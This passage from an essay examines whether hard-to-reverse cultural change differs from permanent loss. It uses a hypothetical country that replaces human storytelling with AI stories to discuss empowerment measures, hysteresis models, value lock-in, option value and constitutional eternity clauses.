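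When applied to people instead of the machine, relative reachability ranks the futures here in the same order as empowerment, but it won't always do so. Suppose that people in the playground future invented a new arrangement, bringing their total to nine. Empowerment would rise to 3.17 bits, the same as in the mixed future, even though the old arrangement was still lost. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection with their conveyor belt example. If the agent swapped the sushi for a vase, empowerment could stay the same although the sushi was gone. Relative reachability would still record the loss, because it checks each state separately. It therefore keeps some of restoration's sensitivity to the loss of particular things, which empowerment lacks.

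### What the numbers leave out

These figures depend on what counts as a separate arrangement. If the company let citizens choose among eight voices for the same AI stories, the formula would give 3 bits, the same as in the playground future. With 1,024 voices, it would give 10 bits. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment is too sensitive to how the modeller describes the available actions.

Modellers can partly correct for trivial options. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future count, so a modeller could leave out the storyteller's voice. But someone has to decide that the voice matters less than the plot. If the company asks people who have heard only AI stories, their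 answers will partly reflect tastes formed by those stories.

Changed preferences are a harder problem. Suppose the AI storytellers in the mixed future convince everyone that human stories are childish. People can still reach nine arrangements, so their empowerment remains 3.17 bits, although nobody will ever try most of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* deliberately leaves goals out of the formula and uses the maximum to score a situation, not to predict what the human will do. This is reasonable because people who are content haven't lost an ability by not using it. But the measure gives the same score to people who have compared the alternatives and like what they have as to people who can no longer judge them. Attainable utility does include goals, but the modeller chooses them, so it can't distinguish these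 two groups either.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture largely determines what people want, but maintain that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. We could learn a good deal from such research, such as whether children who heard certain stories slept badly or stopped playing with each other, but not whether their parents were still able to weigh the alternatives. A population could be healthy and cheerful but unable to judge its own culture.

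The example also assumes that people act together. If any change requires seventy of a hundred families and none of the others is acting, a single family has an empowerment of zero, while the hundred together may have more than three bits. Reporting only the group's empowerment would hide how hard it is to get seventy families to agree, but the single family's figure alone would suggest that the families had nothing to gain by trying.

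### Lost traditions as lost alternatives

Restoration and revision capacity are not fully independent, because when nobody can resume a tradition, there is one fewer alternative to choose. How much empowerment falls depends on how the alternatives are related. If the ten arrangements are separate, losing one reduces empowerment from 3.32 to 3.17 bits. Suppose instead that the country has four practices, such as bedtime stories and puppet shows, and can keep or drop each one independently. That gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, or 4 bits. If people forget how to put on a puppet show, only eight arrangements remain, or 3 bits, because every arrangement that included puppet shows is lost too.

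Real traditions probably resemble the second case more often than the first, since people build new practices largely out of old ones. The revivers of Hebrew needed the old texts even though they ended up with a different language. A country that loses many traditions may therefore lose revision capacity faster than one would expect from a list of the losses. But the ten arrangements in the example are fixed in advance, whereas real people can borrow from abroad or invent something new. Children in the playground future might come up with an eleventh arrangement.

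Restoration also depends on revision capacity, and this dependence seems stronger. People can often rebuild a practice from poor records if they can organise, learn and judge results, but even good records are of little use to them if they can do none of these things. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that recovery after a catastrophe needn't reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as enough capacity for a viable human future remains or people can restore it.

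A society can also use its revision capacity to give up a tradition permanently. If most families in the mixed future decided that some of the old stories were cruel and stopped telling them, two generations later perhaps nobody could tell them properly. The country would have one fewer alternative because its people chose to give it up, and they could still choose among the rest.

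## Whether hard-to-reverse change differs in kind from permanent loss

Suppose the grandchildren of the families who gave up the cruel stories wanted them back. Recovering the stories would be slow and perhaps expensive if a few old people still remembered them, but impossible if nobody remembered them and nobody had written them down. It isn't obvious whether these two cases differ in kind or only in degree.

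### A ball in a valley

Ecologists often draw a system that is hard to change back as a ball in a landscape. Buhr and colleagues found diagrams of such changes in more than a third of the 91 articles they analysed, and most showed this picture or curves that express the same idea. The ball rests in a valley, with a second valley beyond a ridge. It rolls back after a small push, but if a push takes it over the ridge, it stays in the second valley. To return, it has to be pushed back over the ridge from that side, where the climb may be much higher. This is called hysteresis, in which a system doesn't return when the cause of a change is gone and needs a larger push back than the one that moved it.

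A small model with two stable states shows how this could happen to storytelling. Suppose a home-made story is worth 4 points to a family when no other family tells stories, and up to 6 points more as others join in, because the children can then share the stories on the playground. If a share *x* of families tells stories, then:

*value of telling stories = 4 + 6x*

At first every family tells stories, which makes storytelling worth 10 points, while AI stories are worth only 8. When better systems raise the value of AI stories to just above 10, every family switches, and storytelling is now worth only 4 to a family that does it alone. If the government then taxes AI stories until they are worth 8 again, no family switches back, because 8 is still more than 4. The tax has to bring the value of AI stories below 4, so reversing the switch takes a drop of more than 6 points, although a rise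 of a little over 2 caused it.

Families could also return to telling stories without a tax. With AI stories at 8 points, telling stories is the better choice once more than two-thirds of families do it. If seventy families in a kindergarten of a hundred switched together, the other thirty would have reason to follow. A tax changes the payoffs until families switch back on their own, whereas a joint switch works with the payoffs as they are.

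Suppose parents had forgotten how to tell stories, so that a family that tried it alone would be worse off than with no stories at all. Even a complete ban on AI stories wouldn't bring storytelling back. Some ecologists reserve "irreversible" for cases like this, in which removing the cause entirely doesn't reverse the change. One study in Buhr and colleagues' sample separates shifts from grassland to juniper woodland that are "truly irreversible" from those that are only hysteretic. Buhr and colleagues also quote the climate scientist Tim Lenton, who calls a change irreversible if recovery takes a larger change in the cause, which is ordinary hysteresis. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether a larger change in the cause would bring recovery.

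Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, applies hysteresis to people's ability to cope with unfamiliar problems. This capacity, *z*, lies between 0 and 1. It grows when people explore, by diagnosing problems and trying alternatives, and it decays when they don't. AI that supplies finished answers reduces exploration, *s*. Battu assumes that people rebuild a capacity faster when they have more of it left, since they need mentors and some existing competence. In the simplest version:

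*yearly change in z = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z*

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and treating the unit of time as a year is only for convenience. Without AI, *s* is 0.85, and capacity settles at about 0.95 if it starts above 0.05 but dwindles towards zero if it starts much below that. With AI at full intensity, *s* falls to 0.25 and capacity dwindles from any starting point. A society that gives up AI completely when its capacity has fallen to 0.10 recovers, but one that waits until 0.04 to do the same doesn't. Battu calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment". The result depends on the assumption that the first bits of a lost capacity are hard to regain. If people could regain them easily, recovery would be smooth, and AI that encouraged people to explore would raise capacity instead.

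Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find a similar tipping point for what a society knows. When a doctor works through a difficult case, she helps her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If AI gives her the answer, she adds nothing, and later the AI has less to draw on. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that general knowledge collapses in this model only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. According to a summary from MIT, the remedy is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, which lets the stock of knowledge rise above the tipping point again, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy, which keeps it there. The moratorium is the extra step needed to reverse the collapse, and a country that had adopted the cap early enough might never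 have needed it.

### States that nobody can leave

In all these models, a large enough push would return the ball. Probability theory has a stricter idea, the absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. Suppose a country where people tell the stories has a 1% chance each year of switching to AI, and a country with AI storytelling has a yearly chance *b* of switching back. Over a very long period, the share of years in which people tell the stories is:

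*b / (0.01 + b)*

If *b* is 2%, people tell the stories in two-thirds of all years, and if it is 0.1%, in about 9%. If *b* is zero, AI storytelling is an absorbing state, and the share of years in which people tell the stories approaches zero, however long they told them at first.

Battu's model contains a state of zero capacity, but a society that starts with any capacity only gets closer and closer to it. However far the decline has gone, enough training could still lift the society back above the threshold. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, likewise call the complete loss of a skill to AI "near-absorbing" rather than strictly absorbing. Once people stop delegating a task to AI, their skill *H* recovers in this model as follows:

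*rate of change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)*

Here *α* is the speed of learning, and *ε* is people's remaining ability to learn the skill from scratch, for instance from manuals or training programmes. If *ε* is zero, people can learn only from others who have the skill, so a society that has lost it entirely never regains it. Any positive *ε* is enough for the society to regain the skill.

Park and colleagues expect recovery to take an extremely long time, roughly in proportion to 1/*ε*. In their own simulations, however, recovery took 28 units of time when *ε* was 0.25 and 77.8 when it was 0.01, so a remaining ability 25 times smaller made the wait less than three times as long. This is because learning speeds up as the skill spreads, much as it would if 300 writers each taught ten people who then taught others. In this equation, each tenfold cut in *ε* adds about the same amount of time to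 the wait instead of multiplying it. Park and colleagues warn that their model's thresholds remain hypotheses until long-term studies have tested them.

### A cost and a waiting time

These models give some support to the view that permanent loss is only the far end of a scale. The wait grows without limit as *ε* approaches zero, but it doesn't jump before *ε* reaches zero. The share of years in which people tell their own stories also falls smoothly as the chance of return falls. And no one could measure whether a society's *ε* was zero or a billionth.

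On this view, every reversal has a cost and a waiting time, and both can be as large as you like. Suppose that wars, inventions and fashions keep shaking the landscape, so that the ball occasionally jumps the ridge without a deliberate push. Battu uses a standard formula from physics for how often this happens. In simplified form, where *h* is the height of the ridge and *c* a constant:

*yearly chance of crossing ≈ e^(−ch/z)*

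Halving the capacity *z* doubles the exponent, which squares the yearly chance. If the chance starts at 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years. After capacity halves, the chance is 0.04% and the wait is 2,500 years. After it halves again, the wait is more than 6 million years. No ridge of finite height makes the wait infinite, but for parents who want human storytelling back, a wait that long would be little better than permanent loss.

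Cost can also make a change irreversible for some people but not for others. A village that can raise $10,000 can't rebuild a $10 million dam, so for the village the loss is the same as if nobody could rebuild it. Everyone who might reverse a cultural change has limited money and a limited lifespan, so this relative irreversibility may be the only kind that people ever have to deal with.

### Lock-in

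Writers on the long-term future usually discuss permanence as "lock-in". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less so afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction is one example of lock-in. Another is global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

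A society can therefore be locked in while it continues to change. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) mentions a society confined to endless cycles of boom and bust. He also imagines that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change a great deal, but the victory could still determine much of what followed.

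MacAskill concludes that lock-in, so defined, is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on events that could easily have gone another way. There is no rule for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so he finds no clear boundary between lock-in and weaker forms of path-dependence. Suppose the observer thought AI storytelling had a 10% chance of being the country's long-run arrangement in the first year, 55% in the thirtieth and 95% in the sixtieth. The country would be locked in by the end, but there might be no single year in which this happened. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that people might gradually make a society more stable, without any sharp moment of lock-in.

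This definition suits forecasting better than questions about revision capacity. A country would count as locked in if its people had compared all the alternatives, liked what they had and were very unlikely to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish such a society from one that rashly fixed its current opinions. The definition can also miss a loss of revision capacity. If AI systems kept changing a country's stories in ways that nobody could predict or influence, people would have lost all say over those stories, but the stories wouldn't count as locked in because many long-run outcomes would remain likely.

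### Does anything last forever?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could hold a civilisation's values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, he adds, but it "consistently rots". He also argues that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here".

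The historical record mostly supports his view. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. Such regimes have ended because of foreign enemies, resistance at home or the death of a leader whose successors wanted something else. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime, by giving one state a decisive military lead, making dissidents easier to find, and continuing to enforce a dead ruler's wishes. 80,000 Hours still puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a calculation it calls highly simplified.

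The effect of removing one of these forces is hard to estimate. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. The two claims are compatible, since dictators may seldom die of old age but have very different successors when they do.

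Finnveden and colleagues agree with Hanson about the aliens and add that usable resources will eventually run out. They call value lock-in permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, and think that lock-in for millions of years would matter even if it weren't permanent. This definition seems reasonable, since hardly anything would count as permanent if the word had to mean "beyond the end of the universe".

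Hanson's objection also works only for things that someone has to maintain. A regime needs guards, money and loyal successors every year, so it has many chances to fail, whereas a forgotten song stays forgotten without any effort.

### Losing the means of return

The forgotten song is the clearest case for a difference in kind. If the villagers can't afford to rebuild their dam, their richer descendants may do it later, but no amount of money could recover a forgotten song that nobody recorded, because nothing is left to reconstruct it from.

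Few cultural losses are as complete as this. More often, the means of return disappear gradually, and whether the loss is permanent then depends on how fast they disappear. Suppose a country that has switched to AI storytelling has a steady 2% chance each year of switching back. The probability that it still hasn't done so after *n* years is:

*0.98ⁿ*

Return is certain given unlimited time, and the expected wait is 1/0.02, or 50 years. About 13% of such countries would not have returned after 100 years, and fewer than one in 500 million after 1,000 years.

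Now suppose that the chance starts at 2% but shrinks by a tenth each year, as people who remember the old practice die and fewer of the young see any point in it. It is 1.8% in the second year and about one in 8,700 in the fiftieth. It never reaches zero, so in every year the country could still go back. Yet the probability that it never does is about 82%:

*(1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.018) × (1 − 0.0162) × … ≈ 0.82*

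About two-thirds of the countries that ever return do so in the first ten years.

If the yearly chances of return are independent and all below one, a country has a positive probability of never returning exactly when those chances have a finite sum over all future years. If *p* is the chance of return in a given year, the probability of no return that year, 1 − *p*, is at most *e*^(−*p*). Multiplying these bounds over all years shows that the probability of never returning is at most *e*^(−sum), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the chances from some year onwards add up to less than a half, so the country has a better than even chance of not returning from then on. It also has some chance of not having returned before then, since only finitely many years have passed and return wasn't certain in any of them.

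In the shrinking example, the sum is 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. The probability of never returning is therefore between 80% (one minus the sum) and just under 82% (*e*^(−0.2)). The table compares this example with three others.

| Yearly chance of return | Sum of the chances | No return after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% | Infinite | 82% | 13% | Almost 0 | 0 |
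| 2%, shrinking by a hundredth each year | 2 | 82% | 28% | 13% | 13% |
| 2%, shrinking by a tenth each year | 0.2 | 88% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2% divided by the number of the year | Infinite | 94% | 90% | 86% | 0 |

Countries that are certain to return eventually differ in kind from countries that may never return. Which kind a country is depends on how quickly its yearly chance of returning shrinks, not on how small that chance is. A country with a steady chance of one in a million will eventually return, while a country whose chance starts at 50% and halves each year has about a 29% probability of never returning.

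But this difference is a poor guide to what people should want. If the chance of return each year is 2% divided by the number of the year, the country is certain to return eventually, but the probability that it has done so doesn't reach 50% for more than 600 trillion years. If the chance instead shrinks by a hundredth each year, the country may never return, but it is far more likely to return within the next thousand years, so anyone who cares about their grandchildren should prefer this second case.

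The difference is also hard to detect. After ten years, 82% of countries with a steady chance of returning have not returned, and the share is the same for countries whose chance shrinks by a hundredth each year. An observer who only counted returns would need many countries and several decades to tell the two cases apart. She would learn more by checking whether the means of return were shrinking, for example by counting the people who could still teach a child to make up a story.

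Hanson's billion years make little difference to the country whose chance of return shrinks by a tenth each year, because nearly all of its opportunity is gone within fifty years. His point that things change does matter, because the calculation assumes that the chance keeps shrinking. A new fashion from abroad could raise it again, and a failed attempt to return might leave people better organised for the next one. If the chance recovered to 2% even once every century, the yearly chances would add up to infinity over unlimited time, and return would be certain.

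The same condition shows how hysteresis could become a probably permanent loss. In the example based on Battu's formula, the yearly chance of crossing the ridge fell from 2% to 0.04% when capacity halved. If capacity halves every ten years, the yearly chances add up to only about 0.2, nearly all of it from the first decade, and the probability of never returning is about 81%. The ridge stays the same height, and a large enough push would still work in any year, but the people who would have to push become less and less able to do so.

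MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government's leaders are secure for ten years, use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then for another forty, and so on. He gives no exact probabilities, and the result depends on them. If the leaders have a 20% chance of losing power in every stage, they have about an 11% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and are certain to fall eventually. Their average time in power would still be infinite, because the rare regimes that survive many stages last so long. If the risk instead halves with each stage, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the probability that they never lose power is about 65%. For permanence to be possible, the risks in all the stages must therefore add up to a finite number, even if each period of security is longer than the last.

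Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could shrink some of these risks. If an institution stores its values digitally in several places and follows the majority of the copies, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as it adds copies. Adding a few copies each century could keep the total risk from such damage finite. Copying doesn't answer Hanson's point about software, which rots mostly because the world around it changes. For new situations, Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting an AI system in its original state and asking it to judge. That might prevent the values from drifting, but an AI system from centuries earlier might not understand the question.

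### Cannot and will not

A country may have almost no chance of changing, either because nobody can change it or because the people who can don't want to. MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because that would leave out some of the cases that worry him most. For example, powerful people might shape society in a certain way and keep it that way indefinitely. They could change their minds at any time; "it's just that they won't".

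In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. He describes such a dystopia as a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In a related distinction, he divides these worlds by how many of their inhabitants want to live that way. An article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each kind.

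In an enforced dystopia, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people impose an arrangement they want on others who would end it if they could. The rulers could end it but choose not to. The storytelling country would be a mild version if the company insisted on AI stories that most parents disliked.

In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the situation, but it continues because people can't coordinate to end it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society whose two rules require everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each person obeys because the others would kill her if she didn't, though together they could stop at once. The families in the two-state model have a much milder version of this problem. They would each get 10 points if they all told stories, but they stay with AI stories, which give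 them 8, because a family that switched alone would get only 4.

A desired dystopia is a terrible arrangement that most people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that people might hand over more and more to digital minds that turned out not to be conscious. The resulting civilisation could be brilliant, and its members could insist that they were happy, though none of them could be happy or unhappy. The EA Forum article points out that whether this is a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. The same would be true of a country that was content with its AI stories.

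Suppose each of these societies had a one in ten thousand chance of changing in any given year. A forecaster could treat them alike, but each would need a different kind of help. The families might need only a secret ballot and an agreed date, and could then return within a month. A ballot would do little for people under an enforced arrangement, who already know what they want and need either power or a ruler who changes his mind. It would do even less for people who want what they have, because they would need a reason to want something else and the ability to recognise it as a reason.

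For these contented people, the difference between being unwilling to reverse a change and being unable to can blur. MacAskill expects that a future dictator might not need to watch his citizens, because he could have designed them to endorse the regime. He also imagines a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. The zealot still has every option he had before, and nobody would stop him from leaving his church, but he will never leave.

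Such beings are one reason Finnveden and colleagues don't adopt Ord's description of lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". They argue that if someone was created to dislike certain changes, it is often difficult to say what she is able to do. They therefore define lock-in by how likely change is, rather than by whether anyone is able to bring it about. This avoids the difficulty, but it also leaves out the information needed to judge whether people have kept their revision capacity.

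It may be better to ask what people would do if they had a good reason to change. Two rulers might both insist on AI storytelling because they believe it helps children sleep. One would give it up if doctors showed him that it didn't, while the other would dismiss any such finding. If AI stories do help children sleep, both might keep the policy for a thousand years, and their countries would be equally locked in. But the first country would still have a way to correct its ruler's mistakes, and an observer could discover this only by finding out how each ruler responds to evidence against his belief.

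## What reversibility is worth, and which changes should last

A country whose ruler responds to evidence can still correct its mistakes, and economists have a way of estimating what that is worth.

### Waiting to learn

The method goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher wrote about logging a redwood forest, and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, wrote about building a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, people who expect to know more later have a reason to delay a change that can't be undone, even if they don't mind taking risks.

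Suppose the storytelling country is deciding whether to adopt AI storytellers. Adoption is worth 10 points in the first period, because the stories are cheap and children like them. In the second period, it turns out to be either a benefit of 60 or a harm of 50, with equal chances, and by then everyone knows which. The old arrangement counts as zero throughout. If adoption is permanent, its expected value is:

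*10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 50 = 15*

If the country waits, it gives up the first 10 points but adopts only if the news is good:

*½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30*

If it can adopt now and go back for free, it gets the early benefit as well:

*10 + ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 40*

A country that waits can avoid the bad outcome. A careless planner might overlook this and replace the two possible outcomes with their average, which is 5. He would then value adopting now at 15 and adopting later at only 5, so he would adopt now. Henry proved that planners who use averages this way make irreversible changes too often.

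Economists use "option value" for two different amounts, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows how they are related. The first is what a country that has already decided to wait gains from learning, which is 25 points, because it gets 30 instead of 5. The second is what a country gains from being allowed to wait when it could otherwise only adopt for good or never adopt, which is 15 points, because it gets 30 instead of 15. Both amounts depend on the news arriving, since, as the OECD points out, uncertainty and irreversibility don't create option value without an opportunity to learn more.

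Most cultural changes are neither free to reverse nor impossible to reverse. If the news is bad and reversal costs *c* points, the country will either pay *c* or put up with the harm of 50, whichever is less:

*value of adopting now = 40 − ½ × (the smaller of c and 50)*

| Cost of reversal | Value of adopting now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 15 |
| Reversal impossible | 15 |

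When reversal costs 20, adopting now is as good as waiting. Once the cost reaches 50, raising it further makes no difference, because nobody gains by reversing a harm of 50 at that cost or more. A change that is too costly to reverse then has the same value as one that is impossible to reverse, which supports the view that permanent loss is only the far end of a scale.

But this equivalence holds only for a fixed period. Suppose the harm of 50 points recurs in every later period and reversing the change means losing 120 points. People who expect two more periods would rather put up with the harm, while people who expect three would lose 30 fewer points by reversing the change. A longer future or an easier method can make reversal worthwhile, but only if reversal is possible.

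The country may also not know whether it could go back. If adoption has a probability *p* of being permanent, and reversal is otherwise free, adopting now is worth 40 − 25*p*. Waiting is better once *p* exceeds 40%. The country can therefore have a reason to wait without showing that the change is irreversible.

### Learning by trying

Arrow and Fisher's authorities learn about the forest while they leave it alone, but people often can't find out what a cultural change is like without living with it. If the storytelling country could learn nothing without adopting AI stories, waiting would be worth only 5 points, and even permanent adoption would be better.

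A trial might be better still. Suppose a province with a tenth of the population adopts AI stories first, and the rest of the country follows only if they turn out well. Even if the province could never go back, the expected value for the whole country would be:

*1 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 5 = 28.5*

Trying the change in one province first is almost as good as waiting for information that would arrive without a trial. But the people of that province might be stuck with a bad culture for everyone else's benefit, so they should at least have agreed to the trial. The result could also mislead the other provinces. Children in the trial province would still have cousins elsewhere who knew the old stories, and that might hide a harm that appears only when nobody knows them.

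When reversal is easy, the prospect of learning can be a reason to change sooner. Suppose adoption brings 1 point at first, then either a benefit of 60 or a harm of 70, which are equally likely. A country that expected to learn nothing would refuse, because the average result is a loss of 4 points. If it will learn which result is coming whether or not it adopts now, and can reverse without loss, adopting now is worth 31 points and waiting is worth 30.

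### Someone has to notice the mistake

All these figures depend on the assumption that people can still tell a good result from a bad one after the change. That assumption is safer for changes to a forest than for changes to stories, because stories help form the judgement of the people who hear them.

Suppose that when AI stories do harm, there is only a probability *q* that people recognise it. Suppose also that they never mistake a good result for a bad one and can always go back for free. Then:

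*value of adopting now = 15 + 25q*

If people are certain to notice the harm, adoption is worth 40, as before. If they have a 60% chance of noticing, it is worth 30, the same as waiting. If they have no chance, it is worth 15, the same as if nobody could reverse it. In that case, a library with every old book and a free switch back to the old stories would add nothing to the value of adoption, because no one would see a reason to use them.

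The calculation also needs a scale of value that the change doesn't alter. After thirty years of AI stories, citizens might rate a result at +20 that their grandparents would have rated at -50. An economist can work out what follows from either number but can't say which is right. The grandparents' number isn't automatically better, since they may have disliked the stories only for being unfamiliar.

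### A precautionary principle for irreversible harm

Governments could turn this reasoning into a rule, such as the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006). Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should spend money or other resources on an "option" to prevent it later. The storytelling country could pay a few hundred writers to train others, for example, or require schools to set aside an hour a week for children's own stories.

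In the example, free reversal raises the value of adopting now from 15 to 40, so a country that had to adopt at once should be willing to sacrifice up to 25 points to keep reversal free. A country that could wait should sacrifice no more than 10, because waiting already gives it 30.

Sunstein finds the same reasoning in everyday life and in law. Where divorce is difficult, people have more reason to take their time before marrying. Judges who rule narrowly on the facts of one case keep later questions open, though they leave other people to cope with the uncertainty. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action. A similar duty for culture could take little effort to meet. Before replacing its last human storytellers, a school system would have to say who could still do the work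 if the replacement went badly.

The principle is much harder to apply when holding back also causes irreversible losses. Judge Richard Posner argued that cutting greenhouse gas emissions early preserves the option to stop climate change at lower cost later. Sunstein agrees, but notes that the cuts can also have irreversible effects, such as investments a country can't recover or a greater reliance on nuclear power. People then have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. In the storytelling example, a country that waits permanently loses the early benefit of 10 points. If that benefit were more than 25 points, even permanent adoption would be better than waiting.

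Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this objection much further. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which the technology might cure. In his models, people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe rather than wait. He warns in the preface that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors, and that he has set aside which timing would be best for humanity's long-term future. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a strong case for waiting on behalf of later generations, but it shows that delay can permanently close options for people who die before it ends.

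The case for precaution in culture seems strongest when it requires little sacrifice and keeps more than one option open. Paying some people to remain good storytellers doesn't prevent anyone from enjoying AI stories. A ban on AI stories would need a much stronger argument, since it would also prevent the country from finding out whether they were any good.

### Changes that ought to last

Reversibility can also be harmful, because it lets people undo good changes. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France didn't abolish it again until 1848. Anyone who thinks the first abolition was right should wish it had been harder to undo.

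An option-value calculation can show when a country is better off making a change permanent. Suppose people think a change has a 99.9% chance of being a benefit of 60 points and a 0.1% chance of being a harm of 50. The freedom to reverse a mistake is then worth about 0.05 points. But if there is also a 1% chance that a later government reverses a good change out of greed or error, the same freedom creates an expected loss of about 0.6 points, and the country would be better off without it. With these figures, the option to reverse is worth keeping only if the chance that the change is bad exceeds about 1.2%.

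This argument is dangerous because anyone who feels certain can use it. The original US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to its protection of the transatlantic slave trade. In March 1861, a month before the Civil War began, Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a handful of states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead. The politicians who wanted to make slavery permanent could have said the probability that they were wrong was very small.

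A better reason for wanting abolition to last is that restoring slavery would again take from some members of society the ability to change how they live. Enslaved people created a rich culture of their own, but they had almost no say in the laws and customs of the societies that held them. John Stuart Mill made a related argument in *On Liberty* (1859) about someone who sells himself into slavery. He uses his freedom once, to give up all later use of it, so respect for freedom can't be a reason to allow the sale. The case against enslaving other people is stronger, since they haven't agreed to it.

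A rule against slavery removes one option to protect people's ability to choose among the others. Few cultural changes have this justification for permanence. A society that gave up eating meat might hope never to start again, but if a later generation did, it could still decide to stop, whatever harm it had done to animals.

Abolition in the United States has lasted without being legally permanent. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states could repeal the Thirteenth Amendment, but hardly anyone wants them to. People who could restore slavery but know why they shouldn't are also better protected against it than people who can't conceive of it. Forced labour still exists illegally, often under other names, and someone who had learned never to think about slavery might fail to recognise it.

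### MacAskill's lock-in paradox

A culture may be able to stay open to revision only if it makes something permanent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill imagines a "long reflection", in which humanity is safe from disaster and spends perhaps many centuries working out what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. Free speech, political experiments and a variety of cultures would help. But if people can abandon these whenever they like, one aggressive ideology could end the reflection for everyone.

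MacAskill argues that societies have to lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values", which he calls the lock-in paradox. The measures he considers include international rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. An article in Prospect supports his general approach and recommends "meta-values", principles about how to examine and improve moral views rather than views on particular issues. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's hope that if some lock-in is coming anyway, the surviving values will be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

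In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a body powerful enough to protect the reflection might also be powerful enough to lock in everyone's values. He expects values to converge faster under a central regulator than under open competition, and suspects that many people who want such a regulator really want to preserve their own values. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. Hanson's objection applies to a single world authority for open-mindedness. It applies less to many courts, universities, churches and publishers, none of which could overrule all the others, though these would also find it harder to stop an aggressor.

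Part of the paradox comes from the phrase "lock in", which can mean either keeping a practice going for a long time or removing people's ability to end it. If each generation chooses to keep a school that teaches students to question what they have learned, the practice might last for centuries even though people could end it in any year.

Such a practice would still be at risk. If a society has a steady 0.1% chance each year of permanently losing its revision capacity, it has a 90% chance of keeping it for a century but only a 37% chance of keeping it for a thousand years. It has a chance of keeping it indefinitely only if the yearly risk shrinks quickly enough. People could reduce the risk without an unchangeable rule, by getting better at noticing threats and recovering what they have lost.

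### Clauses that no parliament may amend

Some countries have tried to make rules permanent by law. The drafters of West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, who had seen the Nazis dismantle a democracy, included an "eternity clause". It forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, among others, or that abolishes the country's division into federal states. Parliament has amended the rest of the Basic Law more than sixty times. The clause protects the existence of federal states but not their borders, so three of them were able to merge into Baden-Württemberg in 1952.

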